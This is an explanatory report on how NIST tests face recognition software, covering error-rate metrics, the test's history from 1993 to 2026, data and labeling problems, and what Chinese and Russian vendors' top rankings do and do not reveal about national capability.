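# What government benchmark programs reveal about measuring capability across rival nations

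## How face recognition is tested and scored

A government benchmark program is a standing test that a public agency runs on products it did not build, with the same tasks and scoring for every entrant. The US government has tested face recognition software this way since the 1990s. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the test. Developers from any country may enter, and Chinese and Russian companies have often held the top places since 2017, so the results are a long record of one government measuring its rivals' technology. NIST now also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and compared Chinese models with American ones in 2025 and 2026. Face recognition software is much easier to score than AI models of this kind, because two photographs either show the same person or do not.

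### From photograph to decision

Face recognition systems work by comparing two photographs. One is a reference picture, such as a photo from a passport or police file. The other, called the probe, comes from a camera at a gate or from a phone. The software locates the face in each picture and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that should be nearly the same for two pictures of one person and clearly different for two people. The software computes a similarity score from the two templates and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold, choosing whether to tolerate more false matches or more missed ones.

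The score has no unit, and each developer has its own scale. Patrick Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's work, compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the American company Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, and a 2024 algorithm from the French company Idemia gave it 6803.72. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from the Japanese company NEC gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but the match failed because about one pair of strangers in 500 would score that high on NEC's scale.

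Testers therefore compare error rates. Verification (1:1), which means deciding whether two photos show the same person, has two. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Because the scores for different people overlap with the scores for the same person, raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. The system then rejects some genuine pairs that have a poor photograph or many years between the pictures. Reducing both rates takes a better algorithm or better photographs.

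*An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) describes two extremes. A system that rejects everyone keeps out all impostors but also every genuine user, while one that admits everyone lets in both. Between these extremes, a bank might set a cash machine's threshold low to avoid annoying customers, while a secure building needs a high one. The paper also gives figures from a NIST test of voice recognition, which involves the same trade-off. For callers who used only one telephone number, the false rejection rate was 1 percent when the threshold admitted 10 percent of impostors, and 7 percent when it admitted only 1 percent of them.

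A single accuracy percentage hides all of this. The same article describes a small fingerprint test in which only 40 of 1,600 login attempts were genuine, so a machine that refused everybody would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. To avoid this problem, testers usually hold one error rate fixed and report the other, such as the false non-match rate at a false match rate of one in a million.

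Even at a fixed false match rate, how often an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person depends on the photographs used in the test. In US government tests in 1996 and 1997, with the false match rate held at 2 percent, the best algorithms wrongly rejected 0.4 percent of same-person pairs taken on the same day in the same lighting, and 43 percent of those taken more than a year and a half apart.

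### Searching twelve million faces

Identification (1:N) means searching a database, or gallery, of N enrolled people for the person in a photo. The two errors have counterparts here. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for unenrolled people that return someone. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them.

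*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes how NIST scores face recognition on video. The software returns a list of candidates with their scores, and NIST then picks a threshold, say 4.0. The search succeeds if the right person is on the list with a score of 4.498, but counts as a miss if her score is 1.626. NIST repeats the count at many thresholds to produce a curve. To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), it searches for people it knows are not in the gallery and counts how many of those searches return any candidate above the threshold.

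What makes searching hard is the number of chances to go wrong. Apple gives the false match rate of Face ID, the face lock on its phones, as about one in a million, which is ample for a phone that has one owner to compare against. Suppose instead that the gallery holds N people and the person in the probe is not among them. Each comparison stays below the threshold, as it should, with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Any other outcome is a false positive, so

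FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

and when N × FMR is far below one, this is very nearly N × FMR. The table applies the formula to a phone, to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats (an example of Grother's) and to a gallery of 12 million, the size Grother uses to demonstrate searches of police photographs.

| Gallery | N | FMR | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
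| Casino | 500 | 1 in a million | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Police photographs | 12 million | 1 in a million | 12 | 0.999994 |
| Police photographs, higher threshold | 12 million | 2.5 in ten billion | 0.003 | 0.003 |

At the casino's rate, a system that scans 10,000 visitors a day wrongly flags about five of them. In the gallery of 12 million, a threshold good enough for a phone yields about 12 false matches per search, so almost every search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a match. NIST limits FPIR to 0.003 in its identification experiments, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the vendors that NIST tests. Meeting that limit in this gallery requires an FMR of about 2.5 in ten billion, 4,000 times lower than the phone's. The higher threshold this requires also makes the system miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

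The average of 12 holds even if the comparisons are related, because averages still add up, but the FPIR figures assume that the comparisons are independent. Grother shows that very low-resolution pictures can produce high scores between different people, so a probe of that sort may match many strangers at once. When that happens, false matches cluster in a few searches, and fewer searches produce a false match than the formula predicts.

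The formula also uses a single false match rate (FMR) for everyone, which is seldom accurate. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, where false matches occur only within a group. He sets the FMR at one in 100,000 for the smaller group and one in ten million for the larger. A search for someone in the smaller group who isn't enrolled then returns a false match about one time in five, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the larger group, so an average across both groups would be wrong for each.

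The formula does not apply to some software. Most search algorithms make N separate comparisons, but NIST's 2022 technical note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* warns that a significant minority do not. Some of these stabilise the highest scores between strangers, so that FPIR stays about constant as the gallery grows. Testers have to run actual searches to measure FPIR for such algorithms, because they cannot calculate it from one-to-one results.

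Some searches use no threshold. In an investigation, the software may return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however low their scores, for a person to review. The list is never empty, so the software's false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100 percent by design, and avoiding a false match depends on the examiner rejecting all eight faces when none is correct. A low FPIR from a test with a threshold does not measure how well examiners do this.

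### Three kinds of evaluation

All the rates so far come from technology evaluations, in which testers run one or more algorithms on a fixed collection of stored pictures, without a live camera or user. Every entrant gets the same test, and the tester can repeat it years later on new algorithms. It is also the only practical way to measure very rare errors. At an FMR of one in a million, a tester needs about ten million comparisons between different people to see ten false matches. Five thousand stored photographs of different people give about 12.5 million pairs, while walking volunteers through a gate ten million times would be impractical.

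Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) point out in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* that NIST's face recognition test covers only the matching algorithm. It leaves out the rest of a working system, including the user interface, the check that an identity document is real, and the check that a live person, rather than a printed photo or a mask, is in front of the camera.

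A scenario evaluation includes those parts by testing a whole system with recruited volunteers in a setting that imitates the intended use. Fatima and colleagues tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity card, using 3,991 people on their own phones. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of these genuine users and the worst 53.1 percent. Any step could have caused a rejection, from a blurred picture of the card to the face comparison itself, so these figures are not FNMRs and are not directly comparable with NIST's. They are closer, though, to what a person applying for a benefit online would experience. A scenario evaluation cannot be repeated exactly, because each product captures its own pictures and the volunteers never behave the same way twice. It also lacks real stakes, since the volunteers are not in a hurry to catch a flight and few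 are trying to cheat.

An operational evaluation measures a system in actual use. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* gives the example of testing system X on the people who enter secure building Y. This kind of test comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, but its results generalize least well because they depend on the building, its lighting, its staff and its visitors. Errors are also harder to identify than in a laboratory, where the tester knows who is in every photograph. When a system admits an impostor at a real entrance, there is usually no record that the person was an impostor.

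### Hidden data, worn-out tests and general AI models

Developers want to do well in any kind of test an agency runs, so evaluators normally use sequestered data, which they keep and never give to developers. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011) explain in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* that a high score on pictures developers already have may show only that they have tuned their software to those pictures, while the tester wants to know how it copes with new ones.

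A test can saturate even when its data is hidden, meaning that the leading entrants score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Phillips and colleagues describe a "three bears problem", after the porridge in the fairy tale. If the test is too easy, scores crowd together at the top, and if it is too hard, they crowd together at the bottom. Face recognition testers can fairly easily spread the scores out again by using worse photographs or demanding a lower FMR, but the entrants may rank differently under the harder conditions.

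General AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are harder to test in nearly every respect. A face matcher has one task, and testers can check its answers against the name attached to each photograph. Because general models do many kinds of task, testers assemble collections of tests, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs and security exercises, and the models' ranking depends partly on which tests they include. To combine the results into one number, they need a statistical method, such as item response theory, which has its own assumptions.

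Keeping the questions secret is also harder with AI models. If test questions or answers are in a model's training data, which is called contamination, its score rises without any gain in ability. Developers train their models on a large part of the public internet, so a published test can end up in the training data by accident. An unpublished test may not stay secret either, because a tester who uses the developer's online service sends the developer every question. NIST avoids this in its video test of face recognition by having the developer hand over a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own machines. Testers can do the same with an AI model only if the developer releases it for download.

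Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Without these details a score means little, just as an FNMR means little without its threshold. NIST can test the whole range of thresholds, but no tester can try every prompt and tool. Contamination aside, a measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and nobody knows how far above it the true figure lies. If a tester puts more effort into eliciting one country's models than another's, part of the gap it reports will come from that difference in effort.

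The history of these tests gives evidence on three questions. The first is whether a score on stored photographs, or on a set of exam problems, predicts how a product will perform in use. The second is how entrants change what they build, submit and advertise once they know that a test matters. The third is what can be inferred about a country when its companies fill the top of a table of algorithms.

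## The US government's face recognition test from 1993 to 2026

The program grew out of military research. In 1993 the Department of Defense started Face Recognition Technology (FERET), which paid university laboratories to develop algorithms. Until then each laboratory had tested its work on its own photographs, often of a few dozen people, so nobody could tell whose method was better. FERET's managers collected a common database of about 14,000 photographs of some 1,200 people, held part of it back, and ran tests on it between 1994 and 1997. NIST describes the aim as measuring progress and finding where research should go next, which is a more limited goal than advising buyers.

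By 2000 several companies were selling face recognition, and the government started the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) to compare their products. Five companies entered the first test, which used 13,872 photographs. Ten entered in 2002, when the test used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's visa files. The 2006 test combined visa photographs of about 36,000 people with a much smaller set of very sharp portraits. In 2010 NIST searched galleries of more than a million people, as part of a wider program called the Multiple Biometric Evaluation.

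NIST's researchers have often summarized these years by the best false non-match rate (FNMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000.

| Year | Test | Best FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Early laboratory algorithm | 79% |
| 1997 | FERET | 54% |
| 2002 | FRVT 2002 | 20% |
| 2006 | FRVT 2006 | 1% |
| 2010 | Multiple Biometric Evaluation | 0.3% |

The photographs changed along with the software, so the table reflects improvements in both. The 1 percent FNMR in 2006 comes from the sharp portraits. On the small visa photographs, which are closer to those of 2002, the best FNMR was between 2 and 3 percent. That is still a large fall in four years, but an agency with a file of old visa photographs would not have seen a rate of 1 percent.

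### The jump between 2013 and 2018

In 2013 NIST tested searches of mugshots of 1.6 million people. Progress since 2010 had been slow. The Japanese company NEC, which had the best algorithm, had cut its misses by about 30 percent, and the other active developers had cut theirs by about 10 percent. In 2018 NIST ran exactly the same test on new software. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) compares the best results from the two years.

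| What counted as a miss | Best in 2013 | Best in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person not first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person below a threshold that gives false positives in 1 search in 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Since the photographs were the same both times, the whole improvement came from the software. Developers had replaced or rebuilt their older methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from very large image collections to tolerate changes in angle, lighting and expression. In 2018, at least 28 developers beat the 2013 winner. Others had fallen far behind, and error rates in a single scenario ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50 percent.

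The main part of the 2018 test was new and much larger. NIST ran 127 algorithms on 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people. Grother and colleagues explain that a test of this size was necessary because the best-known academic benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, tested an easy task, one-to-one comparison at a very high false match rate. An agency that checks license applications for people who already hold a license under another name may have to search 100 million faces, and it can tolerate very few false positives.

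The results depended heavily on whether NIST applied a threshold, a minimum score for a candidate to count as a match. Without one, an algorithm from Microsoft failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45 percent of searches of 12 million people. When NIST set the threshold to allow one false positive in 1,000 searches, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8 percent of searches, usually because that person was at the top of the list but scored too low. Two Chinese entries missed fewer under this rule, with 12.4 percent for the company Yitu and 10.7 percent for the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology. Microsoft's algorithm was therefore the best choice for a detective who reviews every candidate list, while the one from Shenzhen was better for an office that only has time to check strong matches.

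Grother and colleagues attribute the weak scores to poor pictures, aging and lookalikes. They conclude that for at least a tenth of the images, the score does not distinguish a true match from a false one, so a person has to decide.

### How NIST tests an algorithm

Before 2017, a company that missed a test had to wait three or four years for the next one. That year NIST opened a verification test with no closing date, and it has added new algorithms to the published results ever since. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was already the sixteenth edition of a report first published in 2017. The search test also became continuous in the fall of 2019.

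In 2023 NIST split the program in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) took over the tests of identity, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page the agency still updates. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other questions about a picture, such as whether it is sharp enough to use or blends two people's faces. The rules for taking part stayed the same.

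Any company, research institution or university in the world may enter. NIST charges nothing, though developers bear the cost of adapting their software to its interface. Developers cannot enter anonymously. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) requires two signatures on paper, with business cards attached, and an acknowledgment that NIST will publish the results under the organization's name. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) adds that NIST does not accept email from general addresses such as gmail.com, mail.ru or qq.com, and that the organization must have a real web presence.

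The developer then sends NIST an encrypted library, compiled so that the source code stays hidden. The library has to work behind a fixed interface in the programming language C++, through which NIST's computers pass it photographs and receive templates and scores in return. The work then goes through five steps, and an algorithm has to complete each one before it moves to the next:

1. Validation. NIST runs the library on a few sample images and checks that it gives the same output as it did on the developer's own machine. These images are useless for training and do not necessarily resemble the real test.
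2. Timing. If the software is too slow, NIST sends it back.
3. Full evaluation on the sequestered photographs.
4. Writing the report.
5. Publication.

Several rules prevent developers from improving their scores by any means other than better software. The library must return a template for every picture, even if it finds no face, so a developer cannot avoid errors by rejecting difficult pictures. The library may not contact a server. If NIST catches it trying, NIST stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may withdraw only before NIST receives the software, so it cannot suppress a bad result.

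NIST also supplies no training images and does not let the software adapt to the pictures it processes. Grother and colleagues justify this by pointing out that customers nearly always use face recognition software as delivered, without further training on their own data.

A developer may submit one algorithm every four months. NIST limits submissions partly because of computing costs and partly to slow developers from tuning their software to the test. A developer who could submit every day might try hundreds of small changes and keep the ones that raised the score, until the software worked better on NIST's hidden photographs than on other people's. With three submissions a year, tuning this way is slow but still possible for a company that has been entering since 2017.

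The photographs come from the work of government agencies. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) describes the four main sets:

- Visa photographs of more than 100,000 people from over 100 countries, of all ages. They are small but well posed, and some are copies of paper prints.
- Mugshots of more than a million people, all of them adults in the United States, taken in good conditions. There are 113 pixels between the eyes on average.
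- Border photographs of more than a million travelers, which officers take with webcams and often in a hurry. The light behind the traveler may be strong, part of the face may be outside the picture, and the eyes are only 38 pixels apart on average.
- Kiosk photographs, which a machine takes with nobody supervising. Many people are looking down, and some pictures have other faces in the background.

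In a June 2026 talk, Grother said that NIST's benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement. NIST does not declare any product fit for use or buy software based on the results. Under its agreement, entrants get no special consideration for future contracts, and a company that cites its results must add that they are not an endorsement by NIST. The software does not have to be on sale, so a prototype that customers cannot buy may rank first.

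### Mistakes in the answer key

A tester counts an error whenever the software disagrees with the name attached to a photograph, even if a clerk attached the wrong name and the software was right. These labeling mistakes hardly mattered in 2002, when the best algorithms missed one pair in five, but had become important by 2018. Microsoft's algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45 percent of searches before correction for wrong labels and 0.27 percent after, so about 40 percent of its apparent misses were clerical mistakes. With the strict threshold, the same correction only lowered its miss rate from 15.8 to 15.6 percent.

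In 2019 NIST replaced the mugshots in its verification test because some had the wrong identity labels. A developer's mugshot scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so part of any improvement between them may be due to cleaner data.

NIST (2021) also had to correct its search test results for images that should not have been in the test, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs on the wall behind the person. The correction lowered every algorithm's miss rate.

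The correction also reversed a finding. NIST had compared galleries containing every picture ever taken of each person with galleries containing only the most recent one. In 2018 the full set looked clearly better, with a best miss rate of 0.19 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for the recent pictures. Once NIST had dealt with the bad images, which included tattoos and T-shirts, searches of the recent pictures were more accurate. An agency that had set up its gallery on the earlier advice would have done so partly because of those images.

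Wrong labels also distort the false positive count if one person is in the files under two identities. Suppose two in every 1,000 people whom NIST believes to be absent from the gallery are in it under another name. A perfect algorithm will find them, and NIST will count each one as a false positive. To bring false positives down to one in 1,000, NIST has to raise the threshold until half of these correct matches fall below it. About half of all the other correct matches will then also fall below it, so a perfect algorithm would appear to miss 50 percent of the people it searched for.

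Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, showed a milder form of this in NIST's own data. As the threshold rises, the curve for mugshot searches "hits a wall" because some pairs recorded as different people score as high as true matches. In 2026 he attributed these pairs to people enrolled under two identities and to relatives who look alike, such as twins.

### Where the scores stopped falling

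Algorithms kept improving after 2018. A chart in Grother's 2025 talk orders software by when NIST received it, and the false non-match rate, at a false match rate of one in a million, falls from 28 percent to below 0.2 percent. He meant the chart as a warning to agencies still running old versions. At the same conference, Brendan Klare of the American vendor ROC asked whether the decline in error rates was ending.

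Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones, separately for each kind of photograph. On mugshots, the two groups had almost the same error rates. The newer algorithms made about 1.3 times fewer errors when matching border photographs to kiosk photographs, about 1.5 times fewer when matching visa photographs to border photographs, and over three times fewer when the head was turned by more than 45 degrees. Klare's company, ROC, enters the test and so has an interest in which tests NIST runs, but he used the public table, so anyone could repeat the comparison.

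The threefold gain at steep angles indicates that the technology as a whole was still improving, so the mugshot test had probably saturated. Klare wondered what the remaining errors were and whether all ten leaders were failing on the same pairs. If they were, he suggested, the human labels might be wrong. Some photographs may also be too poor for anybody to match. NIST could drop those or give developers credit for flagging them, which it currently does not do.

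He also suggested that the threshold had become too lenient. NIST scores mugshot verification at an FMR of one in 100,000, and he proposed lowering that to one in ten million or one in 100 million. Such strict limits require very accurate identity labels. A set of a million people yields about 500 billion pairs of different people, so an FMR of one in 100 million allows about 5,000 false matches. If 10,000 of the people appear twice under different names, these duplicates alone exceed the limit. At one in 100,000, the limit is five million false matches, and the duplicates would barely matter.

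The search test already uses lower FMRs than these, and its results support Klare. In 2018 the best algorithm missed 10.7 percent of the people in a gallery of 12 million, at one false positive per 1,000 searches. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2026) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for the current leader, at the same false positive rate and with more than ten million people in the gallery. NIST's removal of bad images explains some of this seventyfold drop, but cleaner data can't account for most of it, since correcting the labels in 2018 changed the figure by only 0.2 percentage points. The software kept improving during years when the mugshot verification scores barely changed.

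In April 2025 Grother announced plans for harder test material, including larger galleries, more profile views, infrared pictures and pairs of photos taken more than 20 years apart. That July NIST stopped accepting algorithms until September 8 so that it could install new computers and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

### The results in 2026

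By October 2026 NIST's verification table listed 451 developers, with one algorithm each. Neurotechnology reports the best and the median false non-match rate (FNMR) for each kind of comparison.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
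| Visa and border, head turned 45 degrees or more | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

On mugshots, the median developer's error rate is within a quarter of a percentage point of the best. A gap of 12 years or more between the pictures no longer raises the leader's error rate, which is another sign that the remaining 0.2 percent has little to do with how difficult the faces are. The other kinds of photograph still separate the developers well. When the head is turned, or when both pictures were taken in a hurry at a border, the median developer makes about 16 times as many errors as the leader. Every developer still fails on some kiosk photographs.

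The top scores are so close that exact ranks mean almost nothing. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that the American company Iris ID ranked 112th on pairs of border photographs. Its false non-match rate (FNMR) was 1.08 percent, less than one percentage point behind the best score in the October table.

A vendor's rank also depends on which column a reader looks at. Klare found that only two vendors ranked in the top ten for every kind of photograph. One of them had the second-lowest average error but appeared fifth in NIST's table, which by default sorts entrants by their visa and border result. He said most people take that default order as the ranking. He advised agencies to treat dozens of vendors as good enough and to choose among them by cost, support and hardware requirements.

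Biometric Update's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) reported in August that the gaps in the search test were also narrowing. There was still room for improvement, though. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the French vendor that came first in the mugshot searches that month, said it had cut its errors on visa and border searches by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

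NIST has also become stricter about who may enter the search test. It already required developers to show high accuracy in verification first (NIST, 2019). In October 2026 it set a new minimum verification accuracy for newcomers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). A plausible reason is the amount of computing required, since every entry means searching a gallery of millions. Meeting the threshold does not show that a product is fit for use.

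### What still fails

In his June 2026 talk "Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?", Grother said that a search will succeed 100 percent of the time if five conditions hold. The algorithm must be a recent one from a leading developer, the person must be in the gallery, the gallery picture must not be too old, nobody must have manipulated the image, and its quality must lie within what he calls the capture envelope. The envelope covers angle, lighting, expression, sharpness, resolution and anything that hides part of the face. An agency controls some of these conditions, such as the age of its software and the quality of its cameras, but it can't control a picture from a street camera or whether the person in it is in the gallery.

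Outside the conditions that face recognition software handles well, misses and false matches can both increase. When a person's head is turned, the software misses more genuine pairs and also gives higher similarity scores to pictures of different people. Raising the threshold is then a poor remedy because it adds to misses that are already too frequent. Children, injuries and very long gaps between pictures also remain difficult.

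Identical twins are hard for algorithms to tell apart, even in perfect photographs. They make up about 0.7 percent of the US population, and a search for one twin can return the other with a high score. Klare doubts that algorithms will ever solve this problem and expects agencies to rely on other records about the person.

Fraud can defeat an accurate algorithm too. A morph is a picture that blends two faces and resembles both. If an accomplice submits it with a passport application, either person may be able to use the passport at the border. Software can learn to spot morphs made with a particular program, but Grother reports that this ability does not carry over to programs it wasn't trained on. Comparing the picture with a live photograph of the traveler is more reliable. NIST tests morph detection separately, in FATE, so a company's rank in face recognition doesn't show buyers how well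 its software detects morphs.

Grother also used his own face to show how far the software had come. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other pictures of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when he used photographs of himself in sunglasses, in shadow or with his head turned 60 degrees. By 2026 a full profile also worked. A few pictures still gave poor results, including a miss (the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates), a weak match in first place, and a hit at rank 15 by a single algorithm, which was Chinese.

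## Chinese and Russian companies at the top of an American ranking

Yitu, a Shanghai startup, first led NIST's verification table in the summer of 2017, a few months after NIST opened that test to continuous entry. Biometric Update reported that Yitu was 2 percent more accurate than Vocord, a Russian company, which scored 93.5 percent. NEC, a Japanese company, had led in 2014.

### The 2017 prize challenge

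Yitu won again that year, in a contest with $50,000 in prize money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted to know how well software recognizes people who are not posing for the camera. Between June and September, NIST tested 41 algorithms from 16 developers, according to its *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017*.

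The verification contest used 141,331 news photographs of 3,548 adults, many with their heads turned or their faces partly covered. The Russian company NTechLab won with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 22 percent at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, and Yitu was a distant second (Grother, Ngan and colleagues, 2017, *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*).

In the search contest, algorithms looked for faces cut from surveillance video of passengers in a gallery of 691,282 posed portraits. Yitu won with an algorithm that missed 20.4 percent of the people it should have found, at one false positive per 1,000 searches. Only 825 of the enrolled people appeared in the videos, so the miss rate was measured on far fewer people than the size of the gallery suggests. NTechLab also won a separate prize for speed, with an algorithm that searched the whole gallery in about 0.6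 milliseconds.

Yitu, a Chinese company, won the search prize partly because of the scoring rule. Without a threshold, software from the Russian company NTechLab put the right person first more often, but many of its correct matches scored too low to pass a strict threshold. IARPA's rule suited a watch list, where most passers-by are not enrolled and false alarms are a serious problem. NTechLab would have won under a rule written for detectives who read through candidate lists.

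The field was also small. It included the French company Morpho (later Idemia) and the American company Rank One (now ROC), but not Microsoft, Google or NEC. Biometric Update's article *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge* nevertheless called the result "a key milestone for the Chinese AI industry". Yitu researcher Shuang Wu was more careful, saying in the same article that a leading algorithm "alone is not enough to solve real-world problems".

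### Margins in 2018 and 2019

In mid-2018 Yitu led the verification table again. The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came second, followed by NTechLab, Vocord and the Chinese company Megvii, according to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. That ranking covered visa photographs and mugshots. Idemia had led on selfies and webcam pictures earlier in the year.

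By November, Chinese entries held the first five places, but they came from only three developers because NIST listed two algorithms each for Yitu and SenseTime. Lee, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, concluded that startups from China were "taking a leading role" in face recognition. She also reproduced a Chinese headline with the bolder claim that Chinese algorithms continued to lead the world, and wrongly described the test as the official guideline for US government purchases.

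Biometric Update's *YITU holds on to place atop NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard* reported that Yitu's FNMR on visa photographs that month was 0.4 percent, at an FMR of one in a million. By April 2019 a new algorithm had lowered it to 0.26 percent. The table shows results that NIST (2019) published then, using each developer's better entry for each kind of photograph. The last column covers "wild" photographs, which are unposed.

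| Developer | Based in | Visa, FMR 1 in a million | Mugshots, FMR 1 in 100,000 | Wild pictures, FMR 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yitu | China | 0.26% | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Tech5 | Switzerland | 0.63% | 1.13% | 1.90% |
| VisionLabs | Russia | 0.66% | 0.41% | 1.93% |
| SenseTime | China | 0.92% | 1.30% | 3.80% |
| SIAT | China | 0.99% | 1.09% | 3.73% |
| Imperial College London | Britain | 1.08% | 0.72% | 1.79% |
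| NTechLab | Russia | 1.11% | 1.12% | 1.73% |
| Vocord | Russia | 1.55% | 1.96% | 3.01% |
| Ever AI | United States | 1.56% | 0.63% | 1.92% |
| Idemia | France | 2.44% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Innovatrics | Slovakia | 2.92% | 3.44% | 1.53% |

Yitu had a large lead on visa photographs, missing 2.6 same-person pairs in 1,000, while Ever AI, the best American entrant, missed 15.6. A university in London also did better in this category than every American company in the table. On mugshots, Ever AI was slightly ahead of Yitu, and VisionLabs beat both. On wild pictures, Innovatrics came first and Idemia second, while Yitu's algorithm ranked 28th.

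The order in the 2018 search test also depended on the measure. In Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018), Grother named Microsoft the best at putting the right person first, while Yitu and SIAT led when NIST applied a strict threshold. The order changed again when the gallery photo was 18 years older than the probe. Grother and colleagues found that Microsoft then failed to put the right person first in 1.6 percent of searches, VisionLabs in 2.4 percent, Yitu in 3.3 percent, Idemia in 5.4 percent and Megvii in 11.1 percent.

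### From a company's rank to a country's

The leading Chinese and Russian developers were better at this task than the other companies that entered, and the number of entrants from the two countries doesn't alone explain their success. *Wired* could identify the home country of just over 60 entrants, and 19 of them were Russian or Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*. Companies from the two countries held the first six places in verification. If 60 entrants were ranked at random, the chance that a given 19 would fill all six top places would be about one in 1,800.

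Many capable companies did not enter the 2018 search test, though. Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM were all absent, as Kaye notes in *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*. Amazon said it could not separate its face recognition from its cloud service, as NIST's rules would have required. IBM was still deciding whether to enter. Neither company's absence is evidence about the quality of its software.

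One company's decision to enter can change how a country ranks. Microsoft entered the search test in 2018, and the United States had the best algorithm on one of the two main measures. Microsoft had no entry in the April 2019 verification table, where the best American company made six times as many errors as Yitu. Taken alone, that table compares China's leading specialists with only the American companies that chose to take part. Grother and colleagues warn that their search report does not measure the abilities of companies and universities that did not enter, unless an entrant had licensed their technology.

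Companies had different incentives to enter. Yitu was young and little known abroad, and a spokesperson told Kaye that it joined because the industry regarded NIST's results as "golden standards". Google and Apple were not trying to sell face recognition to police forces or border agencies, so they had less to gain from a high rank, and a low one would have embarrassed them.

A country's best entry is also a poor guide to the average quality of its products. In April 2019, Chinese entries on visa photographs ranged from 0.26 percent for Yitu to 33 percent for Zhuhai Yisheng, with Beijing Vion Technology at 5.9 percent. American entries ranged from 1.56 percent for Ever AI to 32 percent for Vigilant Solutions. Both ranges are over 20 times as wide as the gap between the two countries' best entries, so a buyer could have learned almost nothing about a supplier's accuracy from its nationality.

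The US government did not buy from the leaders either. In June 2018 the State Department chose Idemia to check passport applications. It cited Idemia's accuracy in NIST's test, but only in comparison with suppliers that were not Russian or Chinese. Ten months later Idemia's best error rate on visa photographs was still nine times Yitu's. The department used the ranking to choose among suppliers it already considered acceptable, and it accepted a less accurate algorithm to exclude the others.

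### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects more broadly to judging national strength by a list of inventors. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the technologies that matter most for economic power are general-purpose ones, such as electricity and computing, which raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them, a process that takes decades. The country that spreads such a technology fastest gains the most, even if another country invented it or has the most advanced companies.

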